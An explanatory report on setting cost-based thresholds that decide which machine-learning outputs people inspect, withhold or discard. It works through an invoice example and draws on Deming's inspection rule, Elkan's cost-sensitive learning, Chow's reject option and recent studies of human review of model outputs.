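# Choosing which model outputs a person should inspect: cost-based thresholds and the reject option

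## What a threshold decides when people check only some of a model's outputs

Banks, hospitals, archives and online platforms use machine-learning models to read documents, audit records and sort posts, and many of them get more outputs than their staff can check. A common approach is to estimate how likely each output is to be wrong. Staff check the outputs whose estimate is above a threshold, and the rest are used unchecked. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to work by Chow and by Hellman in 1970 on classifiers that could decline to answer. Several lines of research have since addressed the problem, using different terms and different rules for setting the threshold.

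### Ten thousand invoices

Suppose a company uses a model to read 10,000 invoices a day and enter the amounts in its accounts. Each reading comes with an estimated probability p that it is wrong. The day's invoices fall into four groups.

| Invoices | p | Expected errors | Expected loss per invoice if released | Expected loss for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.01 | 80 | 1 | 8,000 |
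| 1,500 | 0.10 | 150 | 10 | 15,000 |
| 400 | 0.40 | 160 | 40 | 16,000 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 95 | 95 | 9,500 |
| 10,000 | | 485 | | 48,500 |

In this example, a human check costs c = 2, a wrong amount that gets into the accounts costs L = 100, and discarding a reading and re-entering the invoice costs D = 20, all in the same unit of money.

The example's numbers are fictitious, but *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real system of this kind, built at the Singapore bank OCBC. The system approves a value read from a financial document when its probability of being correct is high enough, and sends the other values to people. The paper treats a wrongly approved value as a financial or compliance error and a needless review as a small efficiency cost, the same imbalance as in the example, where the two costs are 100 and 2. Real invoices can be much harder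 to read than the fictitious ones. On DocILE, a public collection that includes real invoices, the two models tested in the paper read only 52% and 54% of the fields correctly, whereas fewer than one invoice in twenty is wrong in the example. The ratio between the two costs also varies by task. For the moderation of online content, *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of a human review at about 0.64 of the cost of an undetected error, compared with 0.02 in the invoice example.

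The last two columns of the table give expected costs. To calculate an expected cost, multiply the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Releasing an invoice with p = 0.10 costs 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is 10, which is the average over many such invoices.

Two simple policies need no threshold. Releasing everything loses the company 48,500 a day on average, while inspecting everything costs it 20,000 a day, assuming for now that reviewers find every error and repairs are free. Inspecting everything is much better but still wasteful, because checking the 8,000 invoices with p = 0.01 costs 16,000 and prevents expected losses of only 8,000.

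### Threshold and coverage

A threshold on p divides the day's invoices into those that a person checks and those released without a check. Coverage is the share released without a check. With perfect reviewers, the possible divisions look like this:

| Inspect when p is above | Inspected | Coverage | Errors released | Share of released invoices that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (everything) | 10,000 | 0% | 0 | none released |
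| 0.05 | 2,000 | 80% | 80 | 1.0% |
| 0.20 | 500 | 95% | 230 | 2.4% |
| 0.50 | 100 | 99% | 390 | 3.9% |
| 1 (nothing) | 0 | 100% | 485 | 4.9% |

A reviewer who starts with the 100 most doubtful invoices finds 95 errors, but among the 8,000 least doubtful finds only about one per 100 invoices checked. On real documents too, accuracy falls as coverage rises. With their full method, Jin and colleagues could automatically approve 28% of the DocILE fields while keeping errors among the approved fields to 5%. They could approve 49% with a 10% error limit and 67% with a 20% limit.

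Two models with almost the same accuracy can need different amounts of checking. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on audits of patient records. They asked how many finished audits would have to go to a clinician for the system and clinicians together to be right 76% of the time, assuming that clinicians resolve 90% of the cases they get. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 72.8% accurate on its own and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was 72.5% accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its audits and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. A difference like this can arise because one system's stated confidence separates its good audits from its bad ones more sharply, or because the confidence scores are so coarse that the nearest available threshold overshoots the target, as happened with another system in the same test. One such comparison is therefore weak evidence about the quality of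 the scores.

A threshold can decide how closely a person checks each output, even when every output is checked. Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) built such a system for government offices in Bangladesh, described in *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*. A member of staff reviews every record and a second person approves it, so the threshold only chooses between a quick look and a field-by-field review. It sent 52.8% of register index pages to the quick look, and 99.3% of those pages were entirely correct. Because no record skips review, coverage in the strict sense is zero, and the threshold saves minutes per page.

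A company that doesn't set a threshold still has one if the model decides what to escalate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight language models a series of decisions, told them how accurate a prediction would be in each case, and let them either act or escalate to a human. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold, which nobody had chosen, was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a model from the same family. In the invoice example, GPT-5-mini's threshold would send roughly 100 invoices to a person, and GPT-5-nano's would send roughly 2,000.

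### Calibration

All of this arithmetic is correct only if p is calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 150 of the 1,500 invoices with p = 0.10 should be wrong. If 300 were wrong, the day would have 635 errors instead of 485, and releasing everything would cost 63,500.

Calibration is a property of many outputs, so one wrong invoice with p = 0.01 doesn't show that the model is miscalibrated. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the check with weather forecasts published in 1920. On 15 occasions the forecaster gave a chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and it rained on 8 of them, or 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low, though 15 is a small sample. The same check on invoices would need a sample from each group, including the group that nobody normally inspects.

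Calibration alone does not make a probability useful for choosing which outputs to inspect. A system that gave every invoice p = 0.0485 would be perfectly calibrated over the day, but no threshold could separate one invoice from another. Conversely, as Chatrath and colleagues point out, a score can put cases in a good order without being a probability. That is enough for a rule such as "inspect the 500 most doubtful", but not for one that multiplies p by a sum of money.

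The definition above, called confidence calibration, concerns only the answer the model gave. The strongest version requires the probabilities of all possible answers to be right at once. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that the difference matters because the right action sometimes depends on an unlikely answer with severe consequences. Confidence calibration is enough for the invoices as long as every error costs 100. If a misplaced decimal point cost 5,000 and a wrong last digit cost 1, the company would need to know which error was likely, and it could not work that out from p alone.

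### Release, inspect, withhold, discard

"A calibrated probability is not yet a decision", as Jin and colleagues put it. The company can do four things with a doubtful reading:

- It can release it, at an expected cost of 100p.
- It can have a person inspect it, for 2, and then release, correct or discard it.
- It can withhold it, so that the field in the accounts stays blank.
- It can discard it unseen and have the invoice entered afresh, for 20.

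The cost of withholding a value is the hardest of these to estimate, because it depends on what happens to the blank field. If a clerk types in the amount from the paper document, the blank costs about as much as discarding. If the supplier goes unpaid for a month, it may cost more. A blank is at least noticeable, and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, considers a silently wrong value in financial documents more dangerous than a visibly absent one.

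The literature uses "reject" to mean inspecting an output, withholding it, or discarding it as a factory discards a faulty part. This causes much of the confusion in the subject. For Hendrickx and colleagues, a model rejects a case when it returns an empty output instead of a prediction. They add that the task *could* then go to a human expert, but their definition does not require it. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) states that people are not active participants in this theory, which assigns a fixed penalty to abstaining and does not model what happens next. Yet the same survey also describes human overseers who "reject" a prediction after looking at it, which is one possible result of an inspection. Munim and colleagues classify sending uncertain outputs to people as a form of abstention, although their reviewers work from the model's draft and nothing is withheld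 from them.

"Reject" can also refer to a case that no person will inspect. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, describe systems that automatically accept or reject the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to people. A rejected case here is one that the model has confidently placed in the negative class.

The cost depends on what "reject" means. Suppose a report states that the system "rejects" 5% of invoices, the 500 with the highest p. If people inspect those 500, the cost is 1,000. If the company discards them, it is 10,000. If the system merely withholds them, the cost can't be determined from the percentage alone. Chatrath and colleagues similarly criticize abstention rates for leaving out what happens to the cases on which the model abstains. They also distinguish an AI system's conclusion that a patient's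 record lacks the data to settle a question from the decision about whether a clinician should check that conclusion. The conclusion can itself be a correct and complete answer.

### Two meanings of "probability"

The error probability p is not the probability that an item belongs to some class, though a single score often serves for both. Suppose the company runs a second model that sorts invoices into genuine and fraudulent, and let s be its estimated probability that an invoice is fraudulent. If the model always picks the likelier class, its error probability is the smaller of the two class probabilities:

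p = min(s, 1 − s)

An invoice with s = 0.03 gets the label "genuine", and that label is wrong with probability 0.03. An invoice with s = 0.97 gets the label "fraudulent", with the same error probability. The doubtful invoices are those in the middle. One threshold on p therefore becomes two thresholds on s: to inspect whenever p exceeds 0.05 is to inspect whenever s lies between 0.05 and 0.95. Muric and Minton work with two thresholds of this kind, and find that, for a perfect reviewer and a calibrated score, the gain in accuracy from reviewing a case is exactly this minimum. (They write p for the class score, so their symbol and the error probability are easy to mix up.)

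Therefore, p can never exceed 0.5 for such a model. With K possible answers, the most likely one has a probability of at least 1/K, so p is at most 1 − 1/K and can reach 0.95 only if there are at least twenty possible answers. An amount on an invoice has far more than twenty possible values, so the model's most likely reading can still be almost certainly wrong.

The formula fails when the model picks the less likely class, which can be reasonable when one kind of error is more costly than the other. Silva Filho and colleagues give the standard rule: if a false alarm is four times as costly as a miss, the model should label an item positive only when s exceeds 0.8. The model then labels an invoice with s = 0.7 "genuine", and that label is wrong with probability 0.7. The 0.8 threshold determines which label the model gives, not whether anyone checks it.

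Some systems avoid the conversion by estimating correctness separately. Bachar and colleagues train a second, much simpler model to predict from the first model's output whether its label is right, which yields 1 − p directly. The threshold of 0.99 in the Bangladeshi land records applies to the lowest probability that the model gave to any token (a fragment of text, such as a digit) within a field. That minimum tracks errors well, but it is not the probability that the page is right.

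### Four rules for choosing what to inspect

A cost-based inspection threshold sends an output to a person when the expected loss from releasing it, pL, exceeds the inspection cost c, where p is the probability that the output is wrong and L is the loss if it is. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive the equivalent rule of inspecting an output when its probability of being right falls below 1 − c/L. Reject-option classification, which goes back to Chow, has the model withhold its answer when the expected loss from giving it exceeds a fixed penalty for withholding. Other methods set a limit first and derive the threshold from it. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes two versions, one that fixes coverage (the share of cases the model answers) and minimises errors, and one that fixes the tolerable error and maximises coverage. Deferral hands a case to a person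 when that person will probably decide it better than the model, so it needs an estimate of the reviewer's errors as well as the model's.

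## The case for setting an inspection threshold from costs

A cost-based threshold compares two expected costs for each output. Releasing a reading unchecked costs pL on average, while inspecting it costs c whether the reading was wrong or not. With perfect reviewers and free repairs, as before, inspection is the cheaper choice when

c < pL

and dividing by L gives the rule:

inspect when p > c/L

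Checking an output and accepting it unchecked have the same expected cost when p = c/L, where p is the probability that the output is wrong, c is the cost of a check and L is the cost of an uncaught error. If c is larger than L, no output is worth checking, because even a certain error costs less than the check.

For the invoices, c/L is 2/100, or 0.02. The 8,000 invoices with p = 0.01 fall below this threshold and the other 2,000 lie above it. Checking those 2,000 costs 4,000, and the errors among the released invoices cost another 8,000 on average, which makes 12,000 a day. The other possible divisions all cost more:

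| Inspect when p is above | Cost of checks | Expected loss from released errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (everything) | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 0.02 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| 0.20 | 1,000 | 23,000 | 24,000 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 39,000 | 39,200 |
| 1 (nothing) | 0 | 48,500 | 48,500 |

The cheapest policy still lets about 80 wrong invoices into the accounts every day, because finding them would cost more than they do.

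### Weather forecasts and factory parts

Meteorologists call the same rule the cost-loss model. *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, traces it back to Ångström in 1922. Someone who stands to lose L from bad weather, such as ice on a road, can pay C beforehand for protection, such as gritting. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, conclude that if protection costs a tenth of the loss, the user should act whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1. Gritting the road corresponds to inspecting an output, and ice corresponds to a wrong output. The same forecast can serve many users who act at different probabilities because their ratios of C to L differ.

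In *Calidad, productividad y competitividad*, the Spanish edition of *Out of the Crisis*, the statistician W. Edwards Deming (1989) applies the ratio to factories that buy parts from suppliers. He writes k1 for the cost of inspecting one part and k2 for the cost of taking apart, repairing, reassembling and retesting a product that failed because of a bad part. The factory should inspect none of the parts if the fraction of bad ones is reliably below k1/k2, and all of them if it is reliably above.

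Deming's proof compares the average cost of inspecting a part with the average cost of using it uninspected. Let p be the probability that a part is bad, k1 the cost of inspecting it, k2 the cost of using a bad part (not counting its replacement), and k the average cost of finding a good replacement. Inspecting a part costs k1 + pk on average, since the factory replaces it if it is bad. Using it uninspected costs p(k2 + k). The difference is k1 − pk2, which doesn't depend on k, so the two policies break even at p = k1/k2.

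The proof depends on several assumptions. Deming considers one kind of part at a time, and the factory tests every finished product before it leaves the plant. A bad part always makes the product fail that test, and a good part never does. The supplier provides a stock of spares, and Deming treats their price as an overhead that is the same under either policy.

Deming describes a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Only one or two in 10,000 were bad, and replacing a bad one later cost about $30. Testing would break even only if 1 in 100 were bad, so full inspection wasted nearly 30 cents per circuit. Each set had 60 circuits, so the waste came to almost $18 per set, close to a tenth of the manufacturing cost. At a New York bank, checking a transaction cost 25 cents, correcting an error later cost $500, and at least one transaction in 1,000 was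 wrong. That error rate was above the break-even rate of 1 in 2,000, so Deming recommended checking every transaction.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) illustrates the rule with a card game in which changing only the costs reverses the decision. A player deals 15 cards, and every club is a defective part, so p = 0.25. When a check costs $1 and a later repair costs $10, inspecting the whole hand costs about $20 on average, including replacements, and inspecting none costs about $42. When a check costs $2 and a repair $5, full inspection costs about $40 and no inspection about $29. The break-even fraction rises from 0.1 in the first game to 0.4 in the second, while p stays at 0.25.

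Deming's rule is all-or-none because the factory knows only the average quality of its parts. Inspecting a random share f of them costs fk1 + (1 − f)pk2 per part, excluding replacements. This cost is linear in f, so inspecting either none or all of the parts always minimizes it. A company that made computer disks was inspecting 65 of every 1,000 aluminium blanks. Deming put the total cost at 39 cents per blank, which inspecting every blank would have reduced to 20 cents. Even under a policy of no inspection, Deming wanted factories to look at some incoming material so they would notice changes in quality. The rule doesn't include this cost of measuring p.

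Deming remarks that a factory could simply apply the rule lot by lot if every lot arrived with a label giving its fraction of bad parts. Lots don't come with that label, but a calibrated p provides the equivalent for each model output. In the invoice example, if the company knew only that 4.85% of the readings were wrong, it would inspect all 10,000 because the average is above 0.02, at a cost of 20,000 a day. With a separate p for each invoice, it pays 12,000 a day.

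The analogy is weakest at the final test. Deming's factory catches every failed product before it leaves, so k2 is a repair bill that an accountant can look up. A wrong invoice that nobody inspects may never be discovered, or may be discovered when an angry supplier complains. Deming recognised that when a product fails in the customer's hands, repairs are only a small part of the cost, and the loss of future business may be enormous and is impossible to estimate. For a released output, L is usually a loss of this kind.

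### Choosing between two labels with no reviewer

Costs also determine a threshold when nobody is available to check anything. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, considers a model that must label each item positive or negative, and whose user acts on the label. A cost matrix lists the cost of each combination of predicted and true label. Let A be the extra cost of a false alarm, compared with correctly labelling the same item negative. Let B be the extra cost of a miss, compared with correctly labelling the item positive. If s is the probability that the item is positive, the positive label is at least as good when (1 − s)A ≤ sB, or

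s ≥ A/(A + B)

With a false alarm four times as costly as a miss, this gives 4/5, the 0.8 threshold of the earlier fraud example.

Elkan requires both A and B to be above zero, so a wrong label must always cost more than the right one. If a false alarm cost no more than a correct negative while a miss still cost something, the best policy would be to label everything positive, which requires no model.

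The inspection rule is a special case of Elkan's formula. Let "positive" mean that the output is wrong, and let inspecting it be the response to a positive label:

| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | c | c |
| Release | 0 | L |

Here A is c and B is L − c, so the threshold is c/L. Elkan's conditions become c > 0 and L > c, which means that a check must cost something and an error must cost more than a check.

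A cost matrix can meet those conditions and still contain a mistake. Elkan's example comes from a widely used German credit dataset. Its matrix assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults and 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid. Refusing a customer who would have defaulted and lending to one who repays both cost 0. Elkan objects that a bank has the same cash after refusing a loan whether or not the customer would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal must be equal. The mistake is to count forgone profit as a cost in one cell while measuring the other cells from a different baseline.

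Suppose the bank meets one customer of each of the four types. It earns 1 on the good loan and loses 5 on the bad one, for a net loss of 4. Four good loans would earn it 4, which is a difference of 8. The matrix gives costs of 6 and 0 for these two cases, a difference of 6. The mistake doesn't change decisions about individual customers, since under either accounting the bank lends when the probability of repayment exceeds 5/6. But it does distort the totals, so a manager who used them to compare one month's customers with another's would get the difference wrong.

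### Losses that differ from item to item

In many applications L isn't one number. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment of x dollars. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the bank x, and approving a legitimate one earns it 0.02x. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Setting the expected benefits equal gives the probability of fraud above which the bank should refuse:

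(20 + 0.02x)/(40 + 1.02x)

The bank should refuse a $10 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 0.40, a $100 payment if it is above about 0.15, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 0.04. It should therefore refuse some large payments that are very probably legitimate and approve some small ones that are much more likely to be fraudulent.

The same reasoning applies to inspection. Suppose that 400 of the 8,000 safest-looking invoices are for large sums, and that an error in one of them costs 1,000 instead of 100. The threshold for these invoices is 2/1,000, or 0.002, and their error probability of 0.01 is well above it. Inspecting them costs 800 and prevents an expected loss of 4,000. With a single threshold of 0.02, the company would release all 400 without inspection.

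Deming reaches the same result for products assembled from many parts. Each part has its own inspection cost and defect rate, and therefore its own break-even point. The factory inspects a part when checking it costs less than the expected cost of the failures it would cause, regardless of how it compares with the other parts.

Setting a threshold for each item requires estimates of both L and p for that item. Elkan (2001), in *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?*, announces joint work with Zadrozny on this problem, where both the costs and the probabilities are unknown for new cases and must be estimated. With the invoices, if the company infers L from the amount the model read, it relies on a reading that may be wrong. An invoice for 12,500 that the model reads as 1,250 gets a low estimate of L and so a lenient threshold. The company could base L on something else, such as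 the supplier's past invoices.

### A theorem about the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju state the rule as a theorem about a model that either acts on its own prediction or escalates to a person. Let q = 1 − p be the probability that the prediction is right, and let the model escalate whenever q is below a threshold t. If q is calibrated, an error costs L, escalation costs a smaller amount c and a correct action costs nothing, then the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

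t* = 1 − c/L

Acting on a prediction that is correct with probability q costs (1 − q)L on average, where L is the cost of an error, and escalating it to a person costs c. Escalating therefore costs less on average exactly when q < 1 − c/L. Applying this rule minimizes the expected cost of each prediction, so no other policy based on q can have a lower average cost.

A second argument, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use in studying biased probabilities, shows how the cost changes as the threshold moves. Let f(q) describe how often each value of q occurs. The average cost of using threshold t is

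C(t) = ∫ c f(q) dq, for q from 0 to t, + ∫ (1 − q)L f(q) dq, for q from t to 1

A slight increase in t moves the cases at q = t from the second integral to the first, so the slope of the cost is

C′(t) = f(t)[c − (1 − t)L]

The bracket is negative below t* and positive above it. The cost therefore falls as t rises towards t* and rises again beyond it.

The theorem's further claim that t* is the only best threshold holds if some cases have values of q close to t* on both sides, but not in general. No invoice has a p between 0.01 and 0.10, so every threshold in that gap divides the invoices the same way and gives the same cost of 12,000.

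Since the slope is zero at t*, a small mistake in the threshold costs very little. An invoice with p = 0.03 that is released unchecked has an expected cost of 3, when a check would have cost 2. Mistakes are expensive when they release outputs with p far above c/L or send many very safe outputs to reviewers. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that their theorem treats both costs as known and fixed, which they often aren't in practice. This is less serious than it sounds because the cost curve is flat near its lowest point.

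### When a checked output can still be wrong

So far every inspected output has come out right. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, drops that assumption in a theoretical paper on reading invoices, bank statements and similar documents. A field that a person has reviewed is still wrong with a fixed probability r, the residual error. Inspection now costs c + rL on average, and it is the better choice when c + rL < pL, or

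p > c/L + r

If r is 0.05, the threshold for the invoices rises from 0.02 to 0.07. The company still inspects the same 2,000 invoices, but each now carries an expected loss of 5 after the check, which raises the daily cost from 12,000 to 22,000.

If r is high enough, no output is worth inspecting. Lonkar shows that this happens when c/L + r is 1 or more. Even if an output is certain to be wrong, checking it prevents an expected loss of only (1 − r)L, and the check is worthwhile only if that exceeds c. Suppose an error costs 2.20, a check costs 2 and one checked output in ten is still wrong. A check can save at most 1.98, which is less than it costs, so the company should release every output, however doubtful it looks.

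The same thing can happen at much lower values, because p may have a maximum below 1. A classifier that always picks the more likely of two labels has a p of at most 0.5, so none of its outputs are worth inspecting once c/L + r reaches 0.5. In the content moderation study by Bachar and colleagues, a review cost 0.64 times as much as an undetected error. At that ratio, the rule would not send any of such a classifier's outputs to a person. Their system estimates correctness separately, so its p can exceed 0.5.

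Deming's bank example shows how much it can matter that reviewers miss errors. Deming noted that a person checking transactions may find only half of the errors, or two in three at best. If one transaction in 1,000 is wrong, finding half of the errors leaves a residual error rate of 0.0005. Adding this to the break-even rate of 0.0005 gives a threshold of 0.001, which equals the original error rate. Checking every transaction therefore saves the bank nothing, although under the simple rule it had appeared to be worth twice its cost. Deming preferred to have two people do the work independently and a machine compare their results.

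A constant r is a poor simplification for outputs that are already very reliable. With r = 0.05, inspecting an invoice whose p is 0.01 would raise its chance of being wrong from 0.01 to 0.05, which is possible only if reviewers make some correct readings wrong. Lonkar says that a practical version may need to allow for differences in skill between reviewers and for errors introduced during review. The formula is more plausible for outputs well above the threshold, where it makes the essential correction of counting only the reduction in error that the reviewer actually achieves as the benefit of a check.

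### A threshold found by trying out costs

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, chooses a threshold by expected cost without using probabilities. In the scenario, a company uses a language model to draft replies to customers. The model occasionally confuses who received something in the customer's message and addresses the draft to the wrong person. A monitor tracks features inside the model that respond to particular names in the role of recipient, and it flags a draft when they respond strongly enough. A senior agent reviews each flagged draft before it goes out, so in this report's terms the monitor selects drafts for inspection rather than withholding or discarding them.

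Munigety assumes that a wrong reply costs $50 if it reaches a customer and that reviewing a correct draft costs $0.42, or about 30 seconds of work at $50 an hour. Munigety also assumes that 2% of queries lead to a confusion, so without any monitor the errors cost $1,000 per 1,000 queries. Munigety then computes the expected cost for a range of thresholds on the strength of the feature's response. A threshold of 15 gave the lowest cost, $8.96 per 1,000 queries, and the monitor caught 99% of the target cases with almost no false alarms.

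Munigety then varied the assumptions. By this accounting, the monitor with its threshold at 15 saves money as long as a wrong reply costs more than $0.05. It remained the best of the tested options for error rates from 0.5% to 10%. At 20%, flagging a draft whenever either this monitor or a simple sentence parser raised an alarm became cheaper, because catching the extra errors saved more than the extra reviews cost.

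However, the cost formula includes $0.42 for reviewing a correct draft but nothing for reviewing a wrong one, although both reviews take the agent time. This resembles the fault in the German credit matrix, where two entries should have been equal but were not. About 20 drafts in 1,000 are wrong and the monitor flags nearly all of them, so including the missing reviews would add a little over $8 and bring the total to about $17. The break-even loss rises from $0.05 to about $0.47, since catching an error now also includes the cost of a review. As with the German loans, the omission affects the totals much more than the decision, because the probability at which a review becomes worthwhile rises only from 0.0083 to 0.0084.

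The baseline is also too easy to beat. Because the 2% error rate among drafts exceeds c/L (0.0084), the agent would review every draft under Deming's rule, at a cost of $420 per 1,000 queries. That is the cheapest policy without a monitor, so it is the fairer comparison. Even with the missing reviews added, the monitor costs about $400 less than reviewing every draft.

It is much less certain how well such a monitor would detect real mistakes. The model was GPT-2 small, which is very small by current standards, and it picked the right name in every prompt of the initial test. Munigety calibrated the features on whether they responded when a given name was the recipient, not on a collection of wrong replies. The dollar figures are also assumptions, as the paper says. The study is therefore good evidence that the calculation is practical, but weak evidence of how much any company would save.

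Trying out thresholds has the advantage over the formula that it works even if the score is not a calibrated probability. Elkan recommends something similar for naive Bayes classifiers, simple models whose probabilities are usually too extreme but tend to put cases in the right order. The user can experiment to find the score cut-off that corresponds to the desired probability. This requires a set of cases with known answers and has to be repeated whenever the costs change, whereas with calibrated probabilities the user only has to redo one division.

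### Stated stakes and what an auditor can check

The best argument for the cost-based rule is that other people can check the threshold, because it follows from costs the company has stated. An auditor can compare c with time sheets, L with the cost of past errors and p with the results of a random sample. Someone who thinks $50 is too little for a misdirected reply can put in another figure and see what changes. A threshold of 0.95 confidence that somebody picked because it sounded safe has no such figures to check or change.

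The rule can also be used to infer costs from a threshold. Anyone who inspects outputs above a threshold on p is acting as if an error cost 1/threshold times as much as a check. A manager who sets the invoice threshold at 0.20 is treating an error as equal to five checks, or 10, when the figure in the accounts is 100. The thresholds that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured in language models imply that GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error cost about two escalations, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost about eleven. The cost-based rule only requires whoever sets a threshold to write down the assumption about costs that it already implies.

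L is the obvious weak point, partly because of Deming's doubts about lost customers. Lonkar also advises using sums of money only where evidence supports them and otherwise ranking errors by severity. The formula gives no threshold for these errors, because c can't be divided by a rank such as "financially material".

A range for L is often enough, though. With c at 2, any L between 20 and 200 puts the threshold between 0.10 and 0.01 and leads to the same 2,000 inspections, so the company doesn't need to settle whether an error costs 60 or 150. It should still find out whether an error could cost 500, because that would lower the threshold to 0.004 and make all 10,000 invoices worth checking. The company should focus its estimate of L on the values at which the decision to inspect would change for many outputs.

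A company can also abuse the rule by deciding how many checks it wants and then choosing an L that produces that number. Lonkar's framework requires the people responsible to set the weights and limits before they see any test results. Their estimates can still be wrong, but they are harder to adjust to get a desired answer.

### One confidence cut-off for every task

Some will object that a company should have a single confidence cut-off for all its models' outputs, because staff can remember one number, software can apply it everywhere, and nobody has to argue about the cost of each kind of error. Deming's writing lends the objection some support, since he insisted that a rule must be easy to apply and that its total cost includes the trouble of applying it.

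Under Lonkar's formula, using a single cut-off assumes that c/L + r is the same for every task. It isn't in financial documents, where a wrong letter in a paragraph of text does little harm but reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 changes a payment. The loss can also vary within one type of field. In Lonkar's example, a date matters moderately in a search index and critically when it sets a legal filing deadline.

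Suppose the company's model also reads a short description from each of the 10,000 invoices, with the same spread of error probabilities. A wrong description costs 4, because somebody has to look the item up again, and a check still costs 2, so the threshold for descriptions is 0.5. With separate thresholds, the company pays 12,000 for the amounts and 1,760 for the descriptions, or 13,760 in all. The best single threshold, anywhere between 0.01 and 0.10, raises the total to 16,320 because reviewers also check 1,900 descriptions that aren't worth checking. A threshold of 0.5 for both would raise it to 40,960.

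The penalty for using the best single cut-off here is 2,560 a day, about 19%. With two similar tasks, the penalty would be smaller, and a company might reasonably accept it for simplicity. When the tasks' losses differ by a factor of a hundred, a single cut-off either sends reviewers too many trivial errors or lets serious ones through. Sorting tasks into a few classes of loss, each with its own threshold, would recover much of the difference without a separate estimate for every field.

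A uniform rule can keep most of the simplicity if the company states it in money. For every task, the company would inspect an output when its expected loss, pL, is greater than the cost of checking it, plus rL where reviewers leave errors behind. The confidence level that triggers inspection will vary between tasks, just as a road crew and a fruit grower can act at different probabilities of frost.

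## The case for letting the model withhold its answer

Reject-option classification requires only a penalty for withholding an answer, whereas an inspection threshold requires someone to do the inspecting and a known cost for each check. A clerk, a second machine or nobody may handle the withheld case, and this affects the rule only by changing the penalty.

### Machines that read cheques

The idea is older than 1970, the date Hendrickx and colleagues give. VisionBib's bibliography *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues* credits it to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation. Agrawala reprinted the paper in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow studied machines that read numerals and a few symbols in magnetic ink on business documents such as cheques. A read head turned each character into an electrical signal, and the machine looked for the character whose ideal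 signal matched it best. Poor printing and electrical noise could make two characters match almost equally well, so a simple machine could reject the character whenever the second-best match came within a preset fraction of the best.

Chow replaced this rule of thumb with a calculation of expected loss. Each combination of a true character and a decision, including the decision to reject, has a loss. The loss must be greater for a misreading than for a rejection, and greater for a rejection than for a correct reading. Losses can also differ between characters. Chow remarks that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine.

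Chow's paper never mentions what happens to a rejected character. The US National Bureau of Standards' *Automatic Character Recognition* (1961) assumes that an office with a reading machine will keep some of its keypunch operators to type in the documents that the machine rejects. Several machines then under development displayed each unrecognized character so that an operator could enter the right one.

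The Bureau also calculated how many rejections an office could afford. It assumed that an operator earned $4,000 a year and that the office spread the price of the machine over five years, so a $100,000 machine cost $20,000 a year. An office with ten operators was paying them $40,000. If the machine rejected 20% of documents, the office would keep two operators and pay $28,000 in all, and it would break even at a rejection rate of 50%. For a machine costing M dollars and an office with n operators, the break-even rate is

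1 − M/(20,000n)

A $300,000 machine in an office with 50 operators broke even at a 70% rejection rate. The Bureau suggested halving these break-even rates for safety, which still allowed many rejections. But the calculation doesn't account for misread documents, so it can't determine how doubtful a character must be before the machine should reject it.

*Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems* (Wilson, Geist and colleagues, 1996), a report from the same bureau under its new name, describes much the same procedure. A person keys every result whose confidence falls below a threshold, and the cost of keying counts towards the system's total cost. Rejection could greatly improve accuracy. In a 1994 test on answers from census forms, the competing systems misread between 40% and 80% of the fields. After the best system had rejected half of the fields, only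 6.3% of the rest were wrong.

In these offices, then, people typed in the rejected text themselves instead of checking the machine's reading. For the invoices, the corresponding cost is closer to the redo cost D (20) than to the inspection cost c (2).

### Chow's rule

Let an error cost 1 and a withheld answer cost d, and let m be the probability of the model's most likely answer. Giving that answer costs 1 − m on average, while withholding it costs d whether it was right or wrong. Withholding is therefore cheaper when d < 1 − m, which gives the rule:

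withhold when m < 1 − d

Since 1 − m is the error probability p, this is the same as withholding when p > d. If a clerk charges 20 to enter a withheld invoice from scratch, and a wrong amount costs 100, then d is 20/100, or 0.2. The model withholds the 400 readings with p = 0.40 and the 100 with p = 0.95, and outputs the rest. The inequality has the same form as the inspection rule, but uses the cost of withholding instead of the cost of a check.

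Chow's 1957 formula works for losses on any scale. If the loss is w₁ for a misreading, w₂ for a rejection and w₃ for a correct reading, the machine should answer only when the probability of its best candidate exceeds (w₁ − w₂)/(w₁ − w₃). With losses of 100, 20 and 0, the threshold is 0.8, which is again 1 − d, with d = 0.2.

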